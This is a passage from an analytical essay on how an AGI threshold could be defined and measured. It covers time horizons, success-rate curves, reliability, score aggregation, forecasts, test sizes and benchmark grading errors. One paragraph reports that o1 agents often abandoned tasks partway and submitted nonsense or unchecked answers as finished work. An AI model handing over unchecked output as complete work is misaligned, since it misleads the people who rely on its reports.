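Ord's formula was reasonably accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first system Ord considered. METR originally estimated that the system had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80% success rate at 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%; for the latter, the formula predicts 18.

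Ord's formula did badly on Claude Opus 4.5. On the original suite, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. The formula therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR reported 27. Some of this gap may be an artefact. In March 2026, after the 27-minute estimate, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that discourages extreme fits and can make a curve too flat, which makes the 80% horizon too short. Results for a single model are also very uncertain. Still, a formula that is off by a factor of three at 80% is a poor basis for predictions at 95%.

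One alternative is to draw a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, through the two reported points. Another is to use a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's model by letting the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. The table shows the resulting horizons for Opus 4.5. The 289 and 27 minutes are reported figures, and the other numbers are calculated.

| Success rate | Ord's constant risk | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
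|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 1.9 min | 1.2 min |
| 99% | 4.2 min | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The 95% horizon could be 21 minutes by Ord's formula or about 2 minutes by the logistic curve. The example bar sets the 95% horizon at 167 hours. To meet it, a system would need a 50% horizon of about 2,260 hours (13 to 14 working months) by Ord's formula, or about 25,700 hours (nearly 13 working years) by the logistic curve with Opus 4.5's slope. Any forecast of when a system will meet the bar therefore depends on which curve is used.

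Ord dropped his assumption of a constant risk of failure in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that a Weibull curve fitted to METR's data gave a declining risk for every model. A logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, but its 99% horizon was 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The two differ by less in the table because both pass through the same two points. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

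METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. This seems reasonable, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. But a threshold is a fixed level, so knowing how fast a horizon grows doesn't help much if its current value could be off by a factor of ten.

The solution is to measure success at 95% directly. Kwa and colleagues say they couldn't do this with confidence because it needs a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If the scoring program for one task in 20 rejects correct answers, even a perfect system scores only 95%, and a system that just meets the example bar would appear to miss it. Until someone builds such a set, estimates of the 95% horizon will depend mostly on which curve is fitted to the data.

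### Succeeding every time

A success rate averages over tasks and attempts, so a system that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others would score 50%, the same as a system with an even chance on every task. An employer could give the first system only the work it can do, but would have to check everything the second one produced.

A system that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate as one that has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task. Researchers distinguish the two with a measure called pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts. With k = 4, the first system still scores 50%, while the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

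Real systems fall in between. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its 50% horizon on the original suite. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each of the mixed tasks were 50%, its pass^4 (the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed) would be about 35%. Merlet Echavarría (2026), cited in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), found that requiring all four attempts to succeed shortens METR's 50% horizons by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over models.

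Repeated attempts also help to test Ord's later claim that the risk of failure declines as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao shows that a success curve cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours. The system then succeeds at 45% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, Ord's original model would predict 20% at eight hours, since doubling the length squares the success rate. The actual rate would be 36%, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The risk would therefore appear to decline even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

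Zhao therefore compared how often one run succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. The comparison gave no evidence of declining risk for any model. It suggested a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data, as one would expect if early mistakes cause later ones. The newer data are less clear. Zhao could not confidently identify a rising risk for any of the ten strongest models when using only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and it can't distinguish a risk that rises during a task from long tasks being harder per hour.

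*The Ineliminable Anchor* describes more direct experiments on individual steps, in which researchers gave models all the knowledge and plans they needed. In models that answered without extended reasoning, earlier errors made later errors more likely, but the accuracy of Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. A month-long task has far more steps than that, so a tendency for errors to lead to more errors could matter a lot for the example bar even if it doesn't show up in an eight-hour test.

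### Changed conditions and serious failures

A system can also be unreliable in ways that no success rate on a fixed set of tasks would reveal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, borrows from safety-critical engineering and divides reliability into consistency (which pass^k measures), robustness, predictability and safety.

Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions differ from those it was designed for. For example, a bookkeeping system might close the accounts correctly every month until the bank changes the layout of its statements, then make a few errors or fail completely. METR's tasks provide little evidence on robustness because their environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. Conditions are more likely to change over a month than over an hour, so a test for the example bar should include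 changes partway through, such as a tool that stops working or a client who revises the brief.

In this framework, safety concerns how bad the failures are. Two bookkeeping systems may each fail in 5% of months, but one reports that it can't reconcile the accounts, while the other files a false tax return. Engineers in safety-critical fields set a separate target for catastrophic failures. The example bar has no such target, so the two systems would be rated as equal.

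Failures that look like finished work are a particular worry because the person who receives the work has to discover the failure. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classified half of them as premature abandonment, in which the agent stopped partway and submitted either nonsense or an answer it had not checked. Newer models may do this less often, but a success rate alone would not show whether they do.

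Predictability, a system's ability to detect when it is likely to fail, can matter as much as its failure rate. If a system fails at 5% of its tasks but flags nine out of ten of those failures, only 0.5% of its tasks go wrong without warning. An employer might well prefer it to a system that fails at 2% of tasks and flags none.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that more capable systems aren't automatically more reliable, and that capability and reliability need separate evaluations. For an AGI threshold, this suggests adding at least two requirements to the 95% success rate: a minimum pass^k, and a maximum rate of serious failures that the system doesn't report. Both add work to the test, because the first needs repeated attempts and the second needs someone to judge how much harm each failure would have caused.

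### How often professionals succeed

The example bar requires a machine to succeed 95% of the time, but METR's data suggest that skilled people would not reach that rate on long tasks. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%, at tasks lasting 30 seconds or less. On the two suites with longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. On the longest tasks, they often succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts.

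Kwa and colleagues used the same method as for AI to calculate a time horizon for the people who took the tests, and got about an hour and a half. Opus 4.5's horizon on the original suite is three times as long, but this doesn't show that the model is a better engineer than those people. The researchers paid people for up to eight hours per task and had expected a human horizon of around eight hours. They think the measured figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they could earn more. Some people also lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others may have been bored or interrupted.

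People's success rates also fall more slowly than those of AI. Ord points out that people still succeeded more than 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. If their risk of failure were constant, with a half-life of an hour and a half, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. The slower decline may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Or it may come from averaging over people of different ability, just as averaging over easy and hard tasks made the risk appear to decline in the example above.

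No one knows what share of month-long projects professionals complete to a professional standard. If it is 80%, a system that completes 90% would outperform them and still fail the example bar. If AGI means matching or exceeding people, the certifier would then wrongly conclude that the system is not AGI.

There are still reasons to demand more reliability from machines than from people. Offices have colleagues and managers who catch human mistakes, and an employer who replaces a whole team loses some of these checks. Copies of one model are also likely to make more similar mistakes than different people would. If 1,000 accountants have to interpret a new tax rule, some will get it right and the others will probably misread it in several ways, while 1,000 copies of the same system could all make the same error in the same week.

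These are good reasons for an employer or a regulator to require a high success rate before letting a system work unsupervised, but weaker reasons to put that rate into a definition of AGI. Kwa and colleagues quote the researcher Richard Ngo's definition of a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month to do the same task. This definition compares the system with people, so it needs no fixed success rate. A threshold could use such a comparison to determine whether AGI has arrived, and a separate success rate to determine whether anyone may rely on it.

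The comparison would still require measuring how often people succeed when they try as hard as they do in their jobs. Evaluators would need to pay participants enough to keep working for a month even when a task is going badly, and include failed attempts in the rate.

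## Combining breadth and reliability in one bar

A system's breadth, the share of work it can do, falls as tasks get longer and as the required success rate rises. The example bar tests one combination of the two, requiring a share of at least 90% at a task length of 167 hours and a success rate of 95%.

The table below describes two invented systems, a generalist and a specialist, by the share of non-physical occupations that each can cover.

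| Task length | Required success rate | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50% | 95% | 60% |
| One day | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| One month | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| One month | 95% | 2% | 35% |

The generalist is ahead on day-long tasks and the specialist on month-long tasks, at both success rates. Ranking them by a single score requires deciding how much each row counts. A plain average of the four rows puts the specialist ahead by 50% to 47%, but if the day-long rows count double, the generalist leads by 57% to 52%. More testing wouldn't settle how to weight the rows, because that depends on which work matters more.

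This problem mostly affects systems that fall short of the example bar. A system that covers 90% of occupations at 95% success on month-long tasks should also cover at least 90% at any easier setting, because the share falls as the requirements rise. But anyone designing an alarm to sound before a system meets the bar has to judge which systems are close to it, and neither the generalist nor the specialist is clearly closer.

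### Average, lowest score or geometric mean

Even at a fixed task length, a system will do better in some fields than in others. A certifier could average the scores, require every field to pass, or take the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores).

Suppose one system succeeds at 98% of month-long tasks in nine fields but 30% in the tenth, while another succeeds at 94% in all ten. The table shows their results under each rule, with 90% as the pass mark. The last row uses the example bar's rule, which counts the fields where a system reaches 95%.

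| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91%, passes | 94%, passes |
| Geometric mean | 87%, fails | 94%, passes |
| Every field must pass (lowest score) | 30%, fails | 94%, passes |
| Share of fields at 95% or better | 90%, passes | 0%, fails |

The uneven system passes under the averaging rule but fails under the other two standard rules. The example bar ranks the two systems in the opposite order because it ignores failures in the tenth field and gives no credit for 94%. If the even system improved by one percentage point in every field, its breadth would rise from 0% to 100%.

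Another possible score is breadth multiplied by reliability. If breadth is the share of work a system can attempt and reliability is its success rate on that work, the product is the share of all work it completes. The example bar's two percentages multiply to 85.5%. But a system that attempts everything and succeeds 86% of the time would score higher while failing almost three times as often as the bar allows.

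Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the three standard rules as settings of one formula, the generalised mean:

M = ((s₁^r + s₂^r + … + sₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

The s values are the scores, and r sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When r is 1, the formula gives the average. As r approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity, it gives the lowest score.

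Fourati applied this formula to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 averages 58% in the version Fourati used, but its geometric mean is 16%, and its score at r = −1 is 0%. To avoid choosing a single value of r, Fourati averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. If the minimum were 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 40%. A threshold that uses this rule has to specify the minimum, since no practical test can tell a score of one millionth from zero.

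Fourati argues that 24% is a more realistic score for GPT-5 than 58% because it is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on that test. The comparison is weak support for the lower score, since percentages on different tests have no common scale.

The right rule depends on the threshold's purpose. An average suits questions about total economic effect, because money saved on bookkeeping is worth the same whether or not the system can also negotiate. An average weighted by wages can estimate how much paid work a system could take over.

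Requiring every part to pass makes more sense when the parts depend on each other. A system that can't detect when a client has changed the brief won't finish the project, however well it draws. The rule also suits a contract under which somebody loses a valuable right when AGI arrives, because it makes a false alarm less likely, but it makes a miss more likely. If a system meets the standard in 40 occupations, but each test has an independent 2% chance of failing it by mistake, it will fail at least one test 55% of the time.

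The geometric mean is a compromise for abilities that support each other but can also partly substitute for each other. It seems useful for comparing systems in research, but it would be harder to defend in court because a geometric mean of 87% doesn't correspond to any amount of work.

None of these rules suits an alarm about dangerous abilities. A system that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if it can't do bookkeeping, so the alarm should sound when any one ability on a list crosses its threshold. The order in which a system gains abilities can matter too. Morris and colleagues point out that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous if it hasn't yet acquired strong ethical reasoning.

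### How published definitions combine the parts

The Levels of AGI framework from Morris and colleagues is a grid of performance against generality. It defines its middle performance levels by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at the 99th. Systems are either narrow or general, and a general system gets the highest level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks.

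Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share below 100%, but they also suggest that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on six of ten tasks, at the 55th on three, and only as well as an unskilled person on the last. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means 90%, and only an Emerging AGI if it means every task.

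People can also place the same definition at different levels of the framework. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions, but they place OpenAI's Charter at Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile. The Charter refers only to outperforming "humans", so another reader could reasonably place it two levels lower, at the 50th percentile.

Using percentiles avoids demanding more reliability from a system than people achieve. But the levels don't specify a task length, so a benchmark of ten-minute tasks and one of month-long projects could both count as implementing them.

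Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs definitions that somebody can still apply years later, so its questions about AGI list particular tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early wording of its question about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to meet four criteria:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
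- It scores at least 90% on a set of Winograd problems, which test whether a reader understands what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explores all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The site's question about the "first general AI system" is harder to satisfy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of that question, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges and to assemble a model Ferrari using a robot. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer, and answer exam questions across many subjects, scoring at least 75% in each and 90% on average.

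This last requirement combines an average with a minimum, but the March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes only the 90% average. The exam dataset covers 57 subjects, so without the minimum, a system could score 92% in 56 of them and zero in the other, and still pass with an average just above 90%.

Both questions also require a "unified" system, rather than several specialised ones joined together. For example, the system that plays the video game must be able to report its progress in words. The example bar has no such rule, so a developer could meet it with 40 specialist models behind one interface. This probably doesn't matter for a threshold about replacing workers, since employers care whether the work gets done. It matters more if AGI is supposed to mean a system that can take on work it wasn't prepared for.

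The harder question hardly tests for reliability. It requires a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test, but a single demonstration is enough, both for that test and for the model car. A robot with a 10% chance of assembling the car correctly would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI might do remote jobs or help with research before it can assemble the model car the definition requires. But the definition does not require working towards a goal over a long period, so a system could also satisfy it without being able to do most remote jobs. Adding more compulsory tests would fix only the second problem, because no system could meet the definition until robotics caught up.

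In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) showed estimates of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the first general AI system. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,700 and 1,800, so the gap of more than five and a half years probably comes mainly from the definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

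The cost limit and a human baseline fixed at professionals' performance in 2025 close two of the gaps in the example bar, but a system could still meet the definition without being able to replace anyone. The earlier example of a system that can do everything except persuade a reluctant client would qualify by doing 95% of the tasks. Few employers would want a system that costs five times as much as a worker anyway. The definition also omits task length and success rate, so judges would have to decide whether a system that does excellent work but occasionally fails badly "outperforms" a steady professional.

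In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The experts' uncertainty was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

### Requiring both breadth and stability

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) proposes governance tiers that require minimum scores for both breadth and stability. The breadth score covers the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test but weights them unequally: 14% for reasoning; 13% each for knowledge and mathematics; 12% each for working memory and reading/writing; 8% each for visual and auditory processing; 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval; and 6% for speed.

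Reynolds bases these weights on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and on judgements about which abilities the other abilities depend on. He calls the weights illustrative and recommends also publishing the equal-weight score and a range showing how much the result changes with the weights.

Reynolds objects to equal weights partly because a system that can't retain new information is missing something essential to general intelligence. His own weights undermine this argument by reducing memory storage from 10% of the score to 7%. Under them, GPT-5 would rise from 58% to about 65%, even though it scored zero for storage.

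The stability score does more to exclude such a system. It combines three indices, each between 0 and 1:

- Profile stability measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when conditions change. Testers repeat the ten ability tests after a delay, with fewer tools or with reworded questions. If the correlation between the old and new scores is r, the index is (1 + r)/2.
- Durable learning measures how much a system remembers. Testers teach it new facts and procedures, then test it in fresh sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. The index is the average share it retains.
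- Error decay measures whether a system improves with feedback, usually over five attempts. Cutting its error rate from 80% to 20% gives an index of 0.75, with a penalty if some attempts make things worse.

The overall stability score is the geometric mean of the three indices. A system with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores about 0.55, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.67. A system that retains nothing scores close to zero.

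| Tier | Breadth score | Stability score | Other requirements | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after 72 hours | Independent audits, outside attempts to find dangerous behaviour, published results |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | Each index above a level based on human results | Deployment restrictions, alignment tests and an assessment of effects on society |

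Reynolds describes the cut-offs as templates and wants regulators to set the real ones after measuring many models. But some problems with the design would remain even with better cut-offs.

Stability in this sense differs from reliability on long tasks. A system could keep its profile, remember what it learned last week and correct its errors on a puzzle, and still fail every month-long project. A regulator adapting the tiers to the example bar would have to add a success rate at a stated task length.

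The profile index also works poorly for very capable systems. If a system scores about 97% on all ten abilities, the small differences between its scores are mostly noise, so the correlation between two rounds of tests will be close to zero and its profile index will be about 0.5. Even with perfect results on the other two indices, its stability score can then be only 0.79, too low for Tier B or C. By contrast, a system whose scores all fall by half under new conditions has a perfect profile index. Reynolds recognises that problem and recommends reporting the drop in scores separately, but the tiers don't set a limit on it.

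Reynolds argues that requiring both breadth and stability makes the tiers harder to game. This is true if developers want to reach a tier, for example to advertise their system as general-purpose. But the tiers bring audits and restrictions, so developers may prefer to stay below them, which they can do by failing either requirement. A system with a breadth score of 95% and a stability score of 0.7 would not qualify even for the quarterly assessments in Tier A. A regulator worried about such a system could let a high breadth score alone trigger monitoring and require both scores only for the general-purpose label.

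### How each setting moves the date

Changing a number in the threshold also changes when a system is likely to meet it. If time horizons keep growing exponentially, the delay is easy to calculate:

delay = doubling time × log₂(new required horizon / old required horizon)

For example, moving from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month multiplies the required horizon by about 4.2, or about 2.1 doublings. If horizons double every four months, this adds about eight months.

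Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% has a similar effect under Ord's original assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. A system's 80% horizon is then 4.35 times as long as its 95% horizon, so the horizon needs another 2.1 doublings. With a logistic curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio is about 14 and the horizon needs 3.8 doublings.

The table repeats the calculation with two doubling times from METR's January 2026 data, 89 days (the trend since 2024) and 196 days (the trend since 2019).

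| Change to the threshold | Delay at 89 days | Delay at 4 months | Delay at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 95% success, constant risk | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 80% to 95% success, logistic curve | 11 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 40-hour week to 167-hour month | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| One month to three months | 5 months | 6 months | 10 months |

The delays add up. Moving from 80% success on week-long tasks to 95% on month-long tasks takes about a year with constant risk and the fastest trend, but more than three years with the logistic curve and the slowest trend. The logistic figures may be too high, because Opus 4.5's curve is unusually flat. With slopes like those of the systems Kwa and colleagues tested, raising the success rate would add 9 to 12 months instead of 15 at a four-month doubling time.

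The bar's wording can matter as much as its numbers. Defining "a month" as an experienced employee's month instead of a newcomer's would delay reaching the bar by 9 to 17 months, given the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's staff and its contractors and a four-month doubling time.

These figures also give a rough date for when a system could meet the reliability part of the example bar in software work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Assuming constant risk and a horizon that doubles every 89 days from there, a system would reach 95% success on month-long software tasks in about April 2028. With the logistic curve and a 196-day doubling time, it would take until mid-2031.

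All of these calculations assume that the trend holds, which many forecasters seem to doubt. The institute's median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. The best 80% horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours, so even a 196-day doubling time would have led to an eight-hour horizon by August 2027. Most of the survey took place before METR added Mythos Preview, which doubled the record.

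The calculations also assume that progress in software transfers to other work, which is a much bigger assumption for a threshold that covers 90% of occupations. Suppose horizons in the last occupation needed to meet the threshold are a hundred times shorter than in software, but grow just as fast. That occupation would trail software by 6.6 doublings, or 27 months at a four-month doubling time, which is longer than any of the delays in the table. If its horizons grow more slowly, the wait could be far longer, and nobody has measured the trend in enough occupations to estimate it.

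## How many test tasks are needed to show that the bar is met

Completing ten month-long tasks in a row is weak evidence that a system meets the example bar's 95% success rate. A system that succeeds only 80% of the time would also complete all ten in about one out of nine such tests.

If a system's true success rate is r and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks in a row is rⁿ. To be 95% confident that its success rate is above r, testers need a run so long that a system with a rate of exactly r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

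n = ln(0.05) / ln(r), rounded up

This gives 14 tasks for a success rate of 80%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, also gives about 300 for 99%, for each range of task lengths. It adds that the tasks must be highly diverse, or the test could miss the kind that the system fails at in real use. For example, 59 bookkeeping tasks for small shops would be poor evidence about a multinational's accounts.

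Running the same task again is a poor substitute for running a new one. METR runs each of its tasks six times, but when a model always succeeds or always fails at a task, as GPT-5 often did, the last five runs add almost no information.

### What 59 tasks cost

One person would need about 9,850 hours, or five working years, to do 59 month-long tasks. A certifier who used 59 tasks for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would need 2,596 tasks, and the human baseline would take about 430,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. The baseline could take twice as long, because the people METR hired failed about half of their attempts at its longer tasks.

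Money is probably not the main obstacle. At $22 an hour, roughly what clients paid for the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the baseline would cost under $10 million, and at $100 an hour about $43 million. Running the AI system might cost a similar amount. One task in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which models rebuild whole computer programs, cost $2,600 for a single run, and 2,596 runs at that price would cost about $6.7 million. A government could afford this, and so could two companies with billions of dollars at stake in a contract.

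It would be harder to find thousands of professionals with a free month and to write 2,596 projects whose solutions nobody has published. Testers could instead buy finished work from freelancers, as the Remote Labor Index did. But freelancers mostly sell projects they completed, so this would not show how often professionals fail. A certifier needs to know that failure rate if AGI is defined as matching people.

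### Failing a system that is good enough

The 59-task test guards against false alarms, since a system with a true success rate of 95% has only a 5% chance of passing. But it also often fails systems that are much better than the bar requires. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of passing all 59 tasks. If it is equally good in all 44 occupations, it would pass in about 24 of them on average, far short of the 40 that the example bar requires. To have an even chance of passing in at least 40, it would need a true success rate of about 99.8%.

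The remedy is to use more tasks and allow some failures. In every row of the table, a system that succeeds 95% of the time has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing in any one occupation. The last two columns are for a system that succeeds 99% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Tasks per occupation | Human hours for 44 occupations | Chance of passing in one occupation | Chance of passing in at least 40 of 44 |
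|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 430,000 | 55% | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1 | 93 | 680,000 | 76% | 1% |
| 2 | 124 | 910,000 | 87% | 32% |
| 3 | 153 | 1.1 million | 93% | 82% |
| 4 | 181 | 1.3 million | 96% | 98% |

Tripling the number of tasks nearly eliminates the misses for this system, but not for one only slightly above the bar. A system with a true success rate of 96% would have about a 15% chance of passing the 181-task test in any one occupation. To raise that chance to 90%, testers would need roughly 3,700 tasks per occupation. No affordable test can separate 96% from 95% on month-long work, so whoever writes the threshold has to decide whether, for systems near the bar, it is worse to miss one that meets it or to pass one that doesn't.

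Testers could save work by sampling occupations as well as tasks. If they drew 19 occupations at random and the system qualified in all of them, they could be 95% confident that it qualifies in at least 40 of the 44. This would cut the work by more than half, but it assumes that the test result for each occupation is correct. Even with 181 tasks per occupation, a system with a 99% success rate would pass in all 19 only about half the time.

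Accepting less confidence also reduces the number of tasks needed. At 80% confidence, 32 straight successes are enough to show a success rate above 95%, but a system with a rate of exactly 95% would pass such a test about one time in five. That error rate might be acceptable for an alarm that only prompts closer inspection, but not for one that ends a company's rights.

### The long tasks that exist

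Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people eight hours or more, and eight hours is about a twentieth of the length the example bar requires. Even a perfect score on all 31 would show only that the true success rate is above 90%.

This shortage makes the time horizons of strong models very uncertain. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could test the limits of its abilities.

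The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too, because METR mostly estimated them instead of timing people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this in mind. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's data are therefore much better for tracking a trend than for deciding whether a system has crossed a fixed threshold.

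Analysts disagree on whether METR's 80% horizons are too long or too short. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and finds that these horizons are about ten times too long. METR's own review of modelling choices (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives shorten recent models' 50% horizons but often lengthen their 80% horizons. More long tasks would help to settle this. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots as test suites add such tasks, so that readers can check whether difficulty for AI still rises with the time humans need.

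METR has since expanded its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, already includes work on the scale of the example bar. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code and match the original's output on tests, some of which it never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

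But MirrorCode has only 25 programs, so a perfect score would show a success rate above 89%, and only on the task of copying software whose behaviour is already fixed. The original programs are also public, so models may have memorised some of them. Models rebuilt some programs that they did not appear to have memorised, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success, though Epoch cannot rule out that it helped.

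### Tests that reject correct work

All these calculations assume that testers can tell success from failure. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, describes how errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100% however good models become. If the scoring rejects correct work on 5% of tasks, a perfect system would pass all 59 tasks only about 5% of the time, the same as a system with a 95% success rate on a test without errors. Adding tasks does not help, because the perfect system's expected score stays at 95%. If the error rate were 1%, a perfect system would have a 55% chance of passing the 59-task test, the same as the 99% system in the table.

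Audits of well-known benchmarks have found fault rates far above this. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The hidden tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so they rejected valid solutions that used any other name.

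The 59.4% fault rate applies only to those problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. But even if all the others are sound, the 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a human check, identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249.

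The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. It must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks were broken because their tests checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Such tests can cause a false alarm for an AGI threshold. If graders accept 30% of bad work, a system with a true success rate of 93% appears to meet a 95% bar.

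Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which appeared in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The errors occurred even though mathematics problems have short, checkable answers, which should make them easier to grade. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. An initial AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

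A certifier could examine every failed task by hand and discard the faulty ones. This is practical for a strong system because it fails few tasks. But examining failures alone can only raise the score, since tasks where bad work was wrongly accepted would still count as successes. The certifier also has to examine a sample of the successes, and for month-long projects, examining each one could take days.

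### Grading a month of open-ended work

Much month-long work has no answer that a program can check. As Lee points out, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR's reliance on automatic scoring because it favours tasks with little room for judgement. METR has also found that automatic scoring can overstate agents' performance. Agents did substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead.

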